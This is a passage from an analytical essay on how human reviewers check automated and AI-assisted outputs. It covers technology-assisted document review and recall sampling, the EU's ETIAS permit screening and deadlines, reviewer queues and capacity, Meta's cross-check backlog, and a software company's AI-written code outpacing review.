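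The main objection to machine drafting is that writing is often part of deciding. A judge who tries to write out her reasons may find that they don't support the result, and change her mind. A language model will usually produce fluent reasons for whichever result she gives it, so she may never notice the weak point. She could reduce this risk by writing the section on the disputed issue herself and leaving the procedural history to the model, although she would then save less time.

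A judge would save the most time if the machine drafted both the result and the reasons, and she only signed off on them. But then she would have no earlier view of her own to compare with the draft. To review it properly, she would have to read the evidence and arguments as if she were deciding the case, which would use up much of the time saved. If she reads only the draft, she can spot contradictions in it, but not that it omits an important argument.

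### Software that sorts the evidence

Before a US civil lawsuit is decided, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds. A large company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and files, too many for its lawyers to read.

Under *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software learns from these examples to sort the rest. The lawyers then read the documents the software marks as likely to be relevant and discard the others unread. In this two-stage review, a missed error is a relevant document in the discard pile. The other side can't challenge the omission because it doesn't know the document exists, and the company doing the search may benefit if its most damaging emails aren't found.

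ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, an article from a trade association for electronic evidence specialists, says that courts' support for parties who choose technology-assisted review (TAR) is well established. Judges and parties were less sure how to show that a search had found enough.

One court dealt with this question in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a lawsuit over chicken prices filed in 2016, in which the plaintiffs alleged that producers had colluded to limit supply. According to CloudNine, which sells document-review software, Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert appointed Maura Grossman, an expert on technology-assisted review, as special master to help the parties resolve their disputes over electronic evidence.

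*Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, January 2018) sets out how the parties must behave, which search technologies they may use and how they must validate the results. It also binds parties that join the lawsuit later. Setting these rules in advance has an advantage over arguing about quality at the end, when each side knows the results and can ask for the test that suits it.

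### Estimating what the search missed

Lawyers generally validate the software's sorting by checking a sample. Suppose a company in a lawsuit collects 120,000 documents. Its software discards 100,000, and lawyers read the other 20,000 and find 9,000 relevant ones. To estimate how many relevant documents the software missed, a lawyer reads 2,000 of the discarded documents, chosen at random, and finds 20 that are relevant.

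That is 1% of the sample, so about 1% of the whole pile, or 1,000 documents, is probably relevant too. The usual measure of success is *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search found:

recall = found ÷ (found + missed) = 9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 1,000) = 90%

Another random 2,000 might have contained 15 relevant documents or 26, so the estimate needs a range. Statisticians calculate it by finding the true rates compatible with finding 20. If 0.61% of the pile were relevant, a sample of this size would contain 20 or more relevant documents just 2.5% of the time. If 1.54% were relevant, it would contain 20 or fewer just 2.5% of the time. The 95% range for the rate is therefore 0.61% to 1.54%, which corresponds to 610 to 1,540 missed documents and recall of 85% to 94%.

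The next table shows what larger and smaller samples would give if 1% of the documents in each were relevant. The hours are based on one minute per document.

| Documents sampled | Relevant ones in the sample | 95% range for recall | Reviewer hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2 | 72% to 99% | 3 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 85% to 94% | 33 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 88% to 92% | 133 |

The best estimate is 90% in every row, but with 200 documents the company can't tell an excellent search from a rather poor one. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 documents takes another 100 hours and halves the width of the range, which might be worthwhile in a billion-dollar case but probably not in a small one. Reading every document would take almost 1,700 hours.

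A low error rate in the discard pile can also be misleading. Suppose the company had discarded a million documents instead of 100,000, and again 1% of a sample of 2,000 were relevant. It would have found 9,000 relevant documents and missed about 10,000, so recall would be only 47%. A lawyer could truthfully report that 99% of the discarded documents were irrelevant, even though the search had missed more than half of the relevant documents.

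### Sampling the lawyers' work as well

The calculation so far assumes that the lawyers judged all 20,000 documents correctly. To test this, the company can draw a separate sample from each pile, or *stratum*. Besides the 2,000 documents sampled from the discarded pile, it might sample 500 of the 9,000 that lawyers marked relevant and 500 of the 11,000 they marked irrelevant. A single random sample of 3,000 from the whole collection would contain only about 225 and 275 documents from those two piles, so the estimates for them would be less precise.

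Suppose that 5% of the documents marked relevant are actually irrelevant, leaving 8,550 relevant ones, and that 2% of those marked irrelevant are relevant, adding 220 missed documents to the 1,000 in the discard pile. Recall is then 8,550 ÷ 9,770, or just under 88%. The correction is small here but could be large if the lawyers were careless, and nobody could detect it by sampling only the software's discards.

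The person who checks the samples should not know which pile a document came from. If she knows the software discarded it, she may assume it is irrelevant, and if she knows a senior colleague marked it, she may not want to disagree. The company can avoid this by mixing the 3,000 documents together and removing the earlier labels, much as DWP does with its referrals. Even then, loyalty to her client may lead her to lean towards "irrelevant" in doubtful cases, which would make recall look better than it is.

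The other side should therefore see not only a percentage but also the relevant documents found in the wrong piles, except any that are legally privileged. If all 20 from the discard pile are copies of emails it already has, the other 980 or so probably matter little. But if one of the 20 describes a secret meeting about prices, the company has a good reason to search the pile again, even with recall at 90%.

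These sampling checks don't depend on how the software works, because they measure what the whole process missed. A company that replaces its older software with a generative model can use the same method, but it should draw new samples, since the old estimate applies only to the old search.

### When the sample shows no errors

If the lawyer reads a random sample of 2,000 discarded documents and finds none that are relevant, the best single estimate is that the search missed nothing, though there may be relevant documents outside the sample. If the true rate of relevant documents is *p*, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the *rule of three*, which says that the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence, when the sample contains no relevant documents.

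For 2,000 documents, the limit is 0.15%, or 150 missed documents in the pile of 100,000, so recall would be at least 98%. For 100 documents, the limit is 3%, or 3,000 missed documents, so recall could be as low as 75%.

The rule is useful for testing claims that a system makes no mistakes. Suppose a judge checks 30 of her chambers' AI-assisted orders at random and finds no invented citations. As many as one in ten of her orders could still contain one. To lower that limit to 1%, she would need to check 300 orders and find no invented citations, and her chambers could take a year to produce that many.

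### The case that nobody drew

A sample audit measures errors but corrects very few of them. In the invented lawsuit, the lawyer found 20 relevant documents and left about 980 others in the pile. If the pile held an email that would have won the case for the plaintiffs, there was a 2% chance that the sample included it. The recall estimate counts that email as one document among 10,000, regardless of its importance.

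Courts may reasonably accept this for documents. Many documents overlap, so a decisive fact often appears in more than one, and the plaintiffs can question witnesses about what is missing. Rulings are different because each one binds particular people, and a correct ruling in another case doesn't make up for a wrong one in theirs.

If a judge's chambers issued 300 orders in a year and audited 30 at random, an order like the one in Mississippi would have a 10% chance of being checked. The audit would not help the people bound by the other 270 orders unless the judge then checked those too.

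## How do border, visa and tax authorities divide the work between two stages?

The European Union has set by law how computers and people share the work of reviewing applications for a travel permit called ETIAS (the European Travel Information and Authorisation System). *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) specifies which applications a computer may approve, which a person must examine, and how many hours each person has. The British benefits department divides work in a comparable way but keeps the threshold of its fraud model secret.

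Citizens of 59 countries who can visit Europe without a visa will need an ETIAS permit to enter any of 30 European countries, according to Frontex, the EU's border agency. Frontex says the system will probably approve about 97% of applications automatically within minutes. *Europe's uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, an article from the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes a profiling tool and a watchlist that will be used to screen both ETIAS and visa applicants.

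Nobody can apply for an ETIAS travel permit yet. The EU had planned to launch the system in the last quarter of 2026 (Which?, *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*), but by August it had postponed the launch without setting a new date (Euronews, *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely*, 2026). Before the October summit of EU leaders, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a launch in 2027. Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*, a Serbian news report, adds that the Commission will set the date once the necessary conditions are in place. In December, Berliner Zeitung's *EU-Reise-App* described ETIAS as not yet introduced.

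The 97% figure is therefore a forecast, and no office has yet had to meet the deadlines with real travellers. The rules have also changed since 2018. A 2021 regulation covers connections between ETIAS and other EU databases, including a criminal records database, so the original list of checks may not be final.

### What the computer may decide

An applicant fills in an online form and pays a fee. The central computer system then compares the form with EU, Europol and Interpol databases. Under Article 20, it checks, among other things, whether the passport has been reported lost or stolen and whether the applicant is wanted for arrest, is banned from entering a country, has overstayed before or has been refused before.

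It also compares the form with two sources made for ETIAS. One is a watchlist of people whom the police suspect of terrorism or other serious crime, or have reason to believe will commit it. The other is a set of risk indicators, which combine traits such as age, nationality, city of residence, education and occupation. A match with a database, the watchlist or an indicator is called a *hit*.

The system issues the permit automatically unless there is a hit, in which case a person has to review the application. The system can therefore approve applications but never refuse them, unlike the benefit office's two-threshold model.

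The drawback is that nobody reads the applications the computer approves. If Frontex's forecast is right, the computer will approve 970,000 of every million applications and leave 30,000 to people. If it could approve only 94% instead of 97%, staff would have twice as many applications to handle.

Before Europol or a member state adds someone to the watchlist, it must assess how the new entry would affect the proportion of applications that go to manual processing. The EU's IT agency has to build a tool for this assessment. The precaution is sensible because a watchlist entry can consist of little more than a surname, with further details added "if available", and a common surname could send thousands of innocent people to a reviewer.

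However, Article 35 sets no limit on how many extra reviews an entry may cause. It also covers only the watchlist. Frontex staff must assess new risk indicators in advance and keep them "targeted and proportionate", but the regulation does not expressly require them to estimate the workload. An indicator could easily create more work than a single name because it describes a group.

Applicants who answer "yes" to any of the form's background questions also get a manual assessment, even if the databases contain nothing on them. Those who falsely answer "no" get an automatic permit unless another check produces a hit, so the questions mostly send honest applicants to the second stage. The questions may still be worth asking, because the authorities can annul a permit if they later discover a false answer.

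### One application, from Friday to Tuesday

Suppose Marko, an engineer from Belgrade, applies at 6 p.m. on a Friday to visit his sister in Vienna. His name matches two watchlist entries, one added by France and an older one added by Italy.

The application first goes to the ETIAS Central Unit, which is part of Frontex. According to Frontex's *ETIAS Central Unit*, the unit will work around the clock and has more than 200 employees, some of whom support travellers and airlines instead of checking applications. Under Article 22, the unit has 12 hours, until 6 a.m. on Saturday.

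Its staff check whether the data match. If the man on the watchlist is 20 years older than Marko, they delete the false hits, and the system issues Marko's permit automatically. If they confirm the match or still doubt his identity, they must send the application on. They have no power to clear Marko just because he seems harmless, which helps explain why 12 hours might be enough.

This quick check should work well for mistaken identities but can do much less about risk indicators. Suppose an indicator covers male engineers aged 25 to 35 from Belgrade. If Marko is 30, the match is correct, but it shows only that he belongs to the group. The Central Unit would have to forward his application and those of everyone else in the group.

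The second stage, a thorough review, takes place in an ETIAS National Unit, which each country designates. Under Article 25, the country whose data caused the hit generally decides. If several countries supplied data, the decision goes to the one that supplied certain serious alerts or, if there are none, the most recent data. France would therefore decide Marko's case, although he is travelling to Vienna. Austria, as his destination, would decide if the only hit came from a risk indicator.

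This rule gives the case to the office most likely to know why the name is on the list. But French officials then judge a suspicion their colleagues recorded, which they may be reluctant to contradict. An Austrian reviewer would be more independent but might have only the entry. For a check on identity and danger, access to the evidence seems more important than independence, as long as Marko can appeal to someone outside the French office.

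Italy supplied one of the entries, so the Central Unit also notifies the Italian office, which has 60 hours to give an opinion. If the notice goes out at 6 a.m. on Saturday, it has until 6 p.m. on Monday. France must decide within 96 hours of the application, which in this case means by 6 p.m. on Tuesday. If Italy uses all its time, the French reviewer has 24 hours left.

The deadline hours appear to include weekends. The Central Unit must operate day and night, but Article 8 requires only that countries give their national units "adequate resources" to meet the deadlines. An Italian office that closed on Saturday and Sunday would have one working day to consider Marko's case.

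The French reviewer can see the application, the hits and any earlier applications from Marko. She then has more options than yes or no. If the form doesn't tell her enough, she can email Marko a request for documents, and he has 10 days to answer. As a last resort, she can invite him to an interview. Using every period in full, the process takes 29 days:

| Step | Maximum time |
| --- | --- |
| Application to request for documents | 96 hours |
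| Marko's reply | 10 days |
| Reply to interview invitation | 72 hours |
| Invitation to interview | 10 days |
| Interview to decision | 48 hours |

If she is still unsure whether she has enough reason to refuse, she can issue the permit with a flag that only border authorities see. A border guard must then take Marko aside for a *second-line check*, a more detailed examination away from the main queue. This passes the case to someone who can question him in person and inspect his passport. However, a reviewer who is short of time may flag a case instead of resolving it, which would move the work to the airport.

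She can also add a flag showing that she investigated a hit and found it false. This may spare Marko some trouble at the border. A reviewer who handles his next application could see the earlier result too, which saves time but makes it tempting to copy the old answer.

### When the reviewer has no choice

For some hits, the national unit must refuse the application, whatever the reviewer thinks. Suppose a woman reports her passport lost, finds it a month later and uses it to apply. Article 26 requires a refusal if the report is still in the Schengen Information System, a European police and border database. If the report appears only in Interpol's database, the reviewer assesses the risk and decides.

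The reviewer must also refuse anyone whom a country has registered for refusal of entry. She can correct a mistaken identity but cannot overturn an unjust ban, so her check hardly counts as meaningful review under the legal tests, which depend on authority to change the result. Arguably, an official already exercised judgment when the ban went into the database. That argument is reasonable if someone examined the person's circumstances at the time, but weak if the ban is old or the facts have changed.

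For certain relatives of EU citizens, the national unit must find out why a country imposed a ban, and disregard the ban if the reason was a risk of illegal immigration. Officials can therefore look into the reasons for an alert when the law requires it. Doing this for everyone would take more time, and the country that issued the ban would have to explain its reasons each time.

A consulted country can also override the reviewer. If Italy gives a negative opinion on Marko, France has to refuse him, even if the French reviewer disagrees. France could, however, overrule a negative opinion from Europol, the EU's police agency, if it recorded its justification.

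The Italian veto complicates an appeal because Marko would have to challenge, in France and under French law, a decision that Italy in effect made. Italy must give reasons for its opinion and put the opinion in the file, so an appeal body has something to examine. But Article 39 exempts France from recording its own reasons when it refuses because of another country's opinion. Marko receives the legal ground for the refusal, such as "security risk", but can learn little from it about what he needs to disprove.

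The limits on automatic decisions are strictest for risk indicators. A national unit may never decide automatically on the basis of such a hit and must assess each applicant individually. If Marko matched only the indicator for young engineers, the reviewer would need a reason to refuse him other than his being a young engineer.

Reviewers' decisions alone will not easily show whether they follow this rule, but the required records should help. The system has to log the date and time of each operation and the name of the person who assessed the risk, and that person has to write down a justification. Like a company's staffing records, the logged times would give only an upper limit on how long an official spent on each case, because she may have done other things while the file was open.

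### What happens when the time runs out

A deadline's effect on people depends on the *default outcome*, which is what happens if nobody acts before it passes. Under the ETIAS rules, the default depends on who fails to respond.

| Who has to act | Deadline | Default outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central Unit | 12 hours from receiving the file | None stated |
| Consulted country or Europol | 60 hours from notification | Counts as a positive opinion |
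| National unit | 96 hours from the application, longer if it asks for more | None stated |
| Applicant, asked for documents | 10 days from the request | Refusal |
| Applicant, invited to an interview | 10 days from the invitation | Refusal |

If the Italian office doesn't answer, the law treats its silence as approval, so one slow office cannot hold up travellers to 30 countries. This rule can also let an error through. The Italians may know something serious about Marko, but if nobody opens the notice until Tuesday, their silence still counts as approval. The French reviewer can tell silence from real approval because an actual opinion comes with reasons. She would be wise to treat silence as no information and rely on her own assessment, which the rules allow.

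If the request for documents lands in Marko's spam folder and he doesn't reply within 10 days, the French authorities must refuse his permit. He can apply again, and the earlier refusal may not automatically lead to another. But the computer also searches for past refusals, so an unread email could send his next application to a reviewer. A reminder halfway through the 10 days would cost almost nothing and could prevent many of these refusals.

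Articles 30 and 32 require the national unit to decide within the deadline, but they leave out the most important default, which is what happens if it doesn't. Suppose the French reviewer is ill and Tuesday evening passes without a decision. Marko then has neither a permit nor a refusal. Before he boards, the airline must check in the system whether he has a valid permit, and the system will return "not OK". The airline risks a penalty if it carries him anyway.

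For Marko, the delay has the same effect as a refusal but gives him fewer rights. A refused applicant learns the legal ground and can appeal, whereas Marko has no decision to appeal. He might be able to complain about the delay under French law, but hardly in time for his flight. Even if France approves him late on Tuesday, the airline may not see the permit at once, because airlines use a separate copy of the data that the system updates daily.

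In some urgent cases, the country a traveller wants to visit can issue a permit under Article 44 before the manual review is complete. It can do so on humanitarian grounds, in the national interest or because of an international obligation. The permit is generally valid only in that country, for up to 90 days. If Marko's sister were dying, Austria could let him come while France was still deciding, but he would have to know about this option and contact the Central Unit to ask for it.

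The rules are more lenient when the technology fails than when a human reviewer is late. If a breakdown makes it impossible for airlines to check permits, they can let passengers board without checking and face no penalty, but a traveller whose review is late has to stay at home. The exemption for breakdowns is understandable, because an outage could ground thousands of people and guards still check them at the border. But guards would also check Marko at the border, so when a reviewer runs out of time, the default could be to issue a permit flagged for a second-line check.

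That default would be riskier for people with a serious hit, such as an arrest warrant. A country could therefore limit it to applicants whose only hit is a risk indicator, since the authorities know nothing incriminating about them. Reviewers might also let such cases lapse deliberately, so someone would have to monitor how often this happened. The Central Unit must already report each year on how far the offices met their deadlines.

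The right default and the right time for review both depend on what an authority can undo. If a tax office fails to read a flagged return in time, it could accept the return as filed and claim any unpaid tax later, provided the law lets it reopen the assessment. But if a visa office doesn't read a student's application until term has started, approving it then can't recover the time she has missed.

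### What happens to the approved applications

Checks continue after an automatic approval. A permit lasts up to three years, and the system compares valid permits with new watchlist entries and new alerts about banned people or lost and stolen passports. If Spain adds a permit holder to the watchlist, a Spanish official receives the holder's application and decides whether to revoke the permit. A border guard also sees every traveller on arrival, and the permit gives no automatic right to enter.

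These checks catch people only when the authorities learn something new about them, so they miss anyone the first stage should have flagged on the information it already had. Article 41, which covers revocation, also doesn't provide for running old applications against new risk indicators. The Commission must review the underlying risks at least every six months, so someone could travel for most of three years on a permit even though the current indicators would have sent their application to a reviewer. This gap may be tolerable, given how little an indicator reveals about an individual.

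The indicators raise a more serious problem, because the Commission can define risks partly from the refusals that ETIAS itself produces. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 applications, and reviewers would refuse 1% of each group if they examined every application. The indicators flag 2,000 applications from the first group and 200 from the second, but are no more accurate than random selection within each group. Reviewers then refuse 20 people in the first group and two in the second. The first group's refusal rate is ten times as high, although the groups are equally risky, and the figures appear to justify watching that group even more closely.

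The regulation partly protects against this by letting the Commission also use data on overstays. The EU's Entry/Exit System records when travellers come and go, whether or not a reviewer looked at their applications. If travellers whose applications were reviewed don't overstay more than the others, officials have a reason to doubt the refusal figures. This works for immigration risks. Terrorism is so rare that there will be almost no outcomes to compare, so the indicators for it will depend much more on what police forces believe.

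The regulation allows indicators to use nationality, and its ban on relying on a single trait covers sex and age but not nationality. Indicators may not use information that reveals ethnic origin or religion. The British benefits department could detect that its model referred foreign nationals unevenly because it compared referrals with final decisions. The Central Unit's annual report must give refusals by country, but the required statistics do not include hits by country, which are needed for the same comparison.

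A sample audit could reveal some of what the first stage misses. Article 7 requires the Central Unit to regularly audit how applications are processed, and an independent board on fundamental rights has access to the audits. The auditors could include a random selection of automatic approvals, as the British department does with its control group, but the article doesn't require it. Even if they checked 3,000 such approvals and found no errors, by the rule of three almost 1,000 out of 970,000 could still be wrong.

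Even that figure would assume that the auditors could recognise an error. An application is approved automatically only when checks of the databases, the watchlist and the applicant's own answers find no problem. An auditor who reread the form would usually reach the same result as the computer, because she would have the same information. To learn more, she would have to ask the traveller for documents, and Article 27 provides for such requests only when a national unit is deciding a case. A useful audit would therefore need either a new power to question a few travellers at random or a comparison of the approvals with what the travellers later did.

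## When does review become a bottleneck, and what gives way?

The ETIAS rules give a national unit 96 hours to decide, but each country has to find enough reviewers to meet the deadline. Having enough depends on meeting Naito's capacity condition, which requires that the number of outputs multiplied by the review time per output not exceed the available reviewer hours. When an office exceeds this limit, its reviewers find a smaller share of the errors.

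An office can also meet the condition and still keep people waiting for a long time, because cases arrive irregularly. On a quiet morning a reviewer runs out of files, and she can't save the idle hour for the afternoon, when five arrive together. For one reviewer with random arrivals, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

average time from arrival to completion = average review time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

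At 50% utilisation, a case takes twice as long as the review itself. At 86% it takes about seven times as long, and at 95% it takes 20 times as long. An office that goes from 86% to 95% takes on only about 10% more work, but its cases take almost three times as long.

The formula assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took the same time, the multiples would be about 4 and 10 instead of 7 and 20. An office with both simple and difficult files therefore has longer waits than one with uniform files, even if both are equally busy.

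Several reviewers who share one queue keep waits much shorter than a single reviewer can, because a case waits only when all of them are busy, and a difficult file holds up just one of them. The table compares one reviewer with a team of eight, for reviews that average 30 minutes.

| Utilisation | One reviewer | Eight reviewers sharing a queue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 86% | 3.6 hours | 46 minutes |
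| 95% | 10 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 99% | 50 hours | 6.5 hours |

These are working hours, so 50 hours is more than a week. The team gets its advantage only if all eight members can take any case. If each specialises in one language or one type of claim, the office has eight small queues, with the waits shown in the middle column. At 100% utilisation or more, the queue keeps growing under either arrangement.

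### An agency with 1,200 reviewer hours

Suppose an agency's model produces 10,000 outputs a month, of which 500 are wrong. Its eight reviewers have 1,200 hours a month for review, combined. A full review takes 30 minutes, so fully reviewing every output would take 5,000 hours. Instead, the reviewers give every output a three-minute check and fully review only those that look doubtful.

The brief check flags 300 of the 500 wrong outputs and 760 of the 9,500 correct ones. Full review then corrects 80% of the wrong outputs that reach it.

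| Step | Cases | Time per case | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief check | 10,000 | 3 minutes | 500 |
| Full review | 1,060 | 30 minutes | 530 |
| Total | | | 1,030 |

The agency corrects 240 errors a month at 86% utilisation. The other 260 take effect, 200 because the brief check missed them and 60 because a full review accepted them. If the agency instead spent all 1,200 hours on full reviews of randomly chosen cases, it would review 2,400 outputs, come across about 120 wrong ones and correct 96. A brief check that misses 40% of the errors is still well worth having. (The example assumes that reviewers never reverse a correct output. If they wrongly reversed 5% of the 760, the net gain would fall from 240 to 202.)

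Suppose the volume grows by 20%. The brief checks take 600 hours and the full reviews 636, for a total of 1,236. The agency is only 36 hours short, but that leaves 72 full reviews undone every month. After a year, 864 cases are waiting, and a newly flagged case waits about three weeks. The reviewers could avoid the backlog by cutting each full review from 30 minutes to 28, and probably nobody would notice.

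If the volume doubles, trimming no longer helps. The brief checks alone take 1,000 hours, which leaves 200 hours for 2,120 flagged outputs, or less than six minutes each. If reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each full review, they complete 400 and correct about 91 of the 1,000 wrong outputs. They would do slightly better if they skipped the brief check and read files at random.

They would do better still if they gave the brief check to only about 11,600 of the 20,000 outputs, chosen at random, and let the rest through unread. The whole procedure would then fit into 1,200 hours and correct about 280 errors. In practice the agency should check somewhat fewer, to keep the queue short. Glancing at all 20,000 would leave far more errors in place, though a manager may find it hard to admit that nobody looked at 8,400 outputs.

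An overloaded agency may also misread its own statistics. When the volume doubles and the reviewers keep checking everything briefly, the number of errors that take effect rises from 260 a month to 909. Corrections fall from 240 to 91, which can make the model look as if it has improved. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond only to the errors they detect.

### More reviewers buy time

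Naito's main result is that hiring a fixed number of reviewers each year cannot keep up with a workload that grows by a constant percentage. The workload eventually exceeds the office's capacity, however much spare capacity the office starts with.

If the agency's volume grew by 30% a year, its 1,200 hours would be enough for about seven months. Doubling the staff to 16 would postpone the problem by another 2.6 years, the time a workload growing at that rate takes to double. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload would delay it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time before an office with fixed capacity is overloaded. Naito therefore favours limits on how much work enters review, such as a cap on submissions per person.

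Naito's projections rest on assumed growth rates, and 30% growth can't continue forever. The argument is strongest for institutions that have to accept work from anyone, such as courts, patent offices and scientific journals. In a hospital where doctors check AI-assisted diagnoses, the number of patients limits the number of outputs, so hiring may well keep pace.

Sudden surges are a more immediate danger. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total. According to Naito, the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

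If the invented agency had one month like that, it would face about 2,780 hours of work and carry almost 1,600 of them into the next. In a normal month it has 170 hours to spare, so it would need more than nine months to catch up, even if the volume returned to normal at once. Without those spare hours, which a budget officer might regard as waste, the agency would never catch up.

### Famous users first

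Meta's cross-check program is a second stage of review that has had a serious backlog. It gives extra human review to certain Facebook and Instagram posts that Meta's systems or moderators have already judged to break the rules, to avoid removing them by mistake. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions and can make policy recommendations, obtained unusually detailed figures from Meta and published them in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* in December 2022.

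Meta wanted a safety net because, at the time, it made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules on content. Even if 99% were correct, it would make a million mistakes a day.

Meta guaranteed the extra review to people and organisations on its lists, including politicians, news outlets, celebrities and advertisers. A regional team that knew the local language read the post. If that team agreed the post broke the rules, a more specialised team examined it, and the case could then go to policy experts, lawyers and finally senior executives. A post could go through five reviews, counting the initial judgment. The process ended as soon as any reviewer found the post acceptable, so each additional stage gave it another chance to stay up.

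Meta's target for the regional team was 12 to 120 hours, depending on how serious the suspected violation was. The average time to a final decision was more than five days overall, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post spent 222 days in the queue. The averages include later reviews, so they are not directly comparable with the target, but 12 days is more than twice the longest target of 120 hours.

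Language may partly explain the long waits for Afghanistan and Syria. Meta can't give a post in Pashto to any free reviewer, so some languages need separate queues with small teams. Posts wait longer for a small team than for a large one, even when both are equally busy. Meta did not give this as the reason, and a lack of staff or unusually difficult posts could also explain the waits.

While a post waited for review, it remained visible, and users could like and share it. Meta acknowledged that posts get most of their views when they are new, so a removal after five days prevents little of the harm. In one case, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent. According to press reports that the Board cites, people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it, a delay Meta blamed on a backlog.

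Meta had chosen to leave the video up by default while it waited for review, which favoured the famous user. For the person in the video, each hour in the queue was therefore as bad as a decision to leave it up.

Everyone else had weaker protection. From 2021, an algorithm also selected posts by ordinary users for extra review, based on factors such as the topic, the expected audience and the chance that the removal was a mistake. The same regional teams reviewed these posts, but only after those by people on the lists. Meta also sent some to outside contractors. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, it "timed out", and Meta applied the original decision without the extra review.

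When reviewers did reach the selected posts, they usually stopped Meta from making a mistake, overturning about 80% of the original decisions in early 2022 and about 70% between March and May. The Board concluded that Meta was very probably enforcing a significant number of wrong decisions on the posts that timed out.

This seems right, although the reviewed posts were not a random sample. The algorithm put the posts with the strongest case for review first, so those left at the end may have contained fewer mistakes. But even if their error rate was half as high, Meta would have wrongly acted against 35% of the posts that timed out. Reviewers spent some of the hours that could have prevented these errors giving second, third and fourth opinions on posts by people on the lists.

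### How Meta cleared the queue

The Board told Meta to stop running cross-check with a backlog. It also told Meta not to do this by changing the threshold so that the algorithm selected fewer posts, which would have hidden the shortage of review capacity. Meta accepted both points and promised deadlines for reviewers and contingency plans for surges. An update to Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) repeated the commitment to reduce the backlog.

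Meta also said that it already removed some extremely serious content while a review was pending, and would look at further options. Removing a post before review is a sensible way to limit the harm it does while it waits in the queue, since the company can restore it if the reviewer clears it. The user loses some of the early audience, so early removal makes most sense when the suspected violation is grave and the first stage is usually right about that type.

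The Board wanted Meta to use its overturn rates for this purpose. If reviewers rarely overturned decisions on a certain type of violation, Meta could act sooner on posts of that type. Meta refused to let past rates influence new decisions, because it might lead to an assumption of guilt before anyone had read the post. But leaving every post up also involves an assumption, namely that the first stage was wrong. For a queue in which reviewers overturn 30% of decisions, that assumption is wrong most of the time. (Meta's overturn rate for users on the lists ranged from 30% to 90% in different periods.)

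By mid-2023, Meta reported that it had cleared the backlogs for users on its lists. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, 90% of the jobs that entered these queues between January and June 2023 took 96% less time to resolve than jobs in the previous six months. That reduction would shorten a five-day wait to about five hours.

The improvement is impressive if reviewers still examined the posts as carefully as before. But the figure excludes 10% of the jobs, which could include cases like the one that took 222 days. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from additional reviewers. In its reply to the Board, Meta said it limited the queue for ordinary users by defaulting to the earlier decision after a certain time, and that it would explore doing the same for listed users when volumes spiked. This method can clear any queue within a week without anyone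 reviewing the posts again.

Accuracy figures would help settle the matter, but the Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. Meta also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while awaiting review. View counts would have measured the harm from delay better than the average number of days, because a post from an account with ten followers does little harm in a week.

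In March 2025, according to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the cross-check team asked the Board for ideas on extending the program to more users. An extension would protect more people from mistaken removals, but unless Meta also adds reviewers or makes fewer initial mistakes, it would raise utilisation and the queue would return.

### Hurried reviewers choose the easier answer

Meta's listed users had to wait, but they got thorough reviews. Other institutions prevent backlogs by spending less time on each case.

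Some of the best evidence on how time pressure affects review comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. The examiners had presumably earned their promotions, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

Having less time led examiners to grant more patents. One likely reason is that granting a patent takes less work than refusing one, which requires the examiner to find an earlier invention and write a reasoned rejection. Time pressure would presumably push reviewers toward refusal in an office where refusing takes one click and approving requires a written justification.

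If a benefit officer can accept the model's output with a click but must write two paragraphs to override it, she will accept more outputs when she is busy, whatever she thinks of the model. An institution that wants careful overrides can require a short note for either decision. This takes longer in total, but hurried reviewers no longer save time by accepting the output.

Thorough review may also be slow to recover after a busy period. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead officials to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them. He reports from his own research that people who had grown used to direct answers from a system later missed even obvious errors. If that also holds in offices, a few hectic months could weaken review long after the backlog has gone. His article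 is a commentary, though, and he doesn't describe an experiment in which the size of the queue varied.

### A software company doubles its output

The most detailed record of review under growing volume comes from a software company. Engineers there submit each code change as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before the engineer merges it into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told his engineers to double their merged pull requests per person within a year, using AI.

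*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. More developers were also submitting changes, so total volume grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

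The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that reviewers approved without comment stayed near 50%. Automated reviewers went from covering about 19% of changes to 84%.

Percentages make it look as though the reviewers cut back, but the total volume had tripled. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, which gives roughly these numbers:

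| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | 145 |
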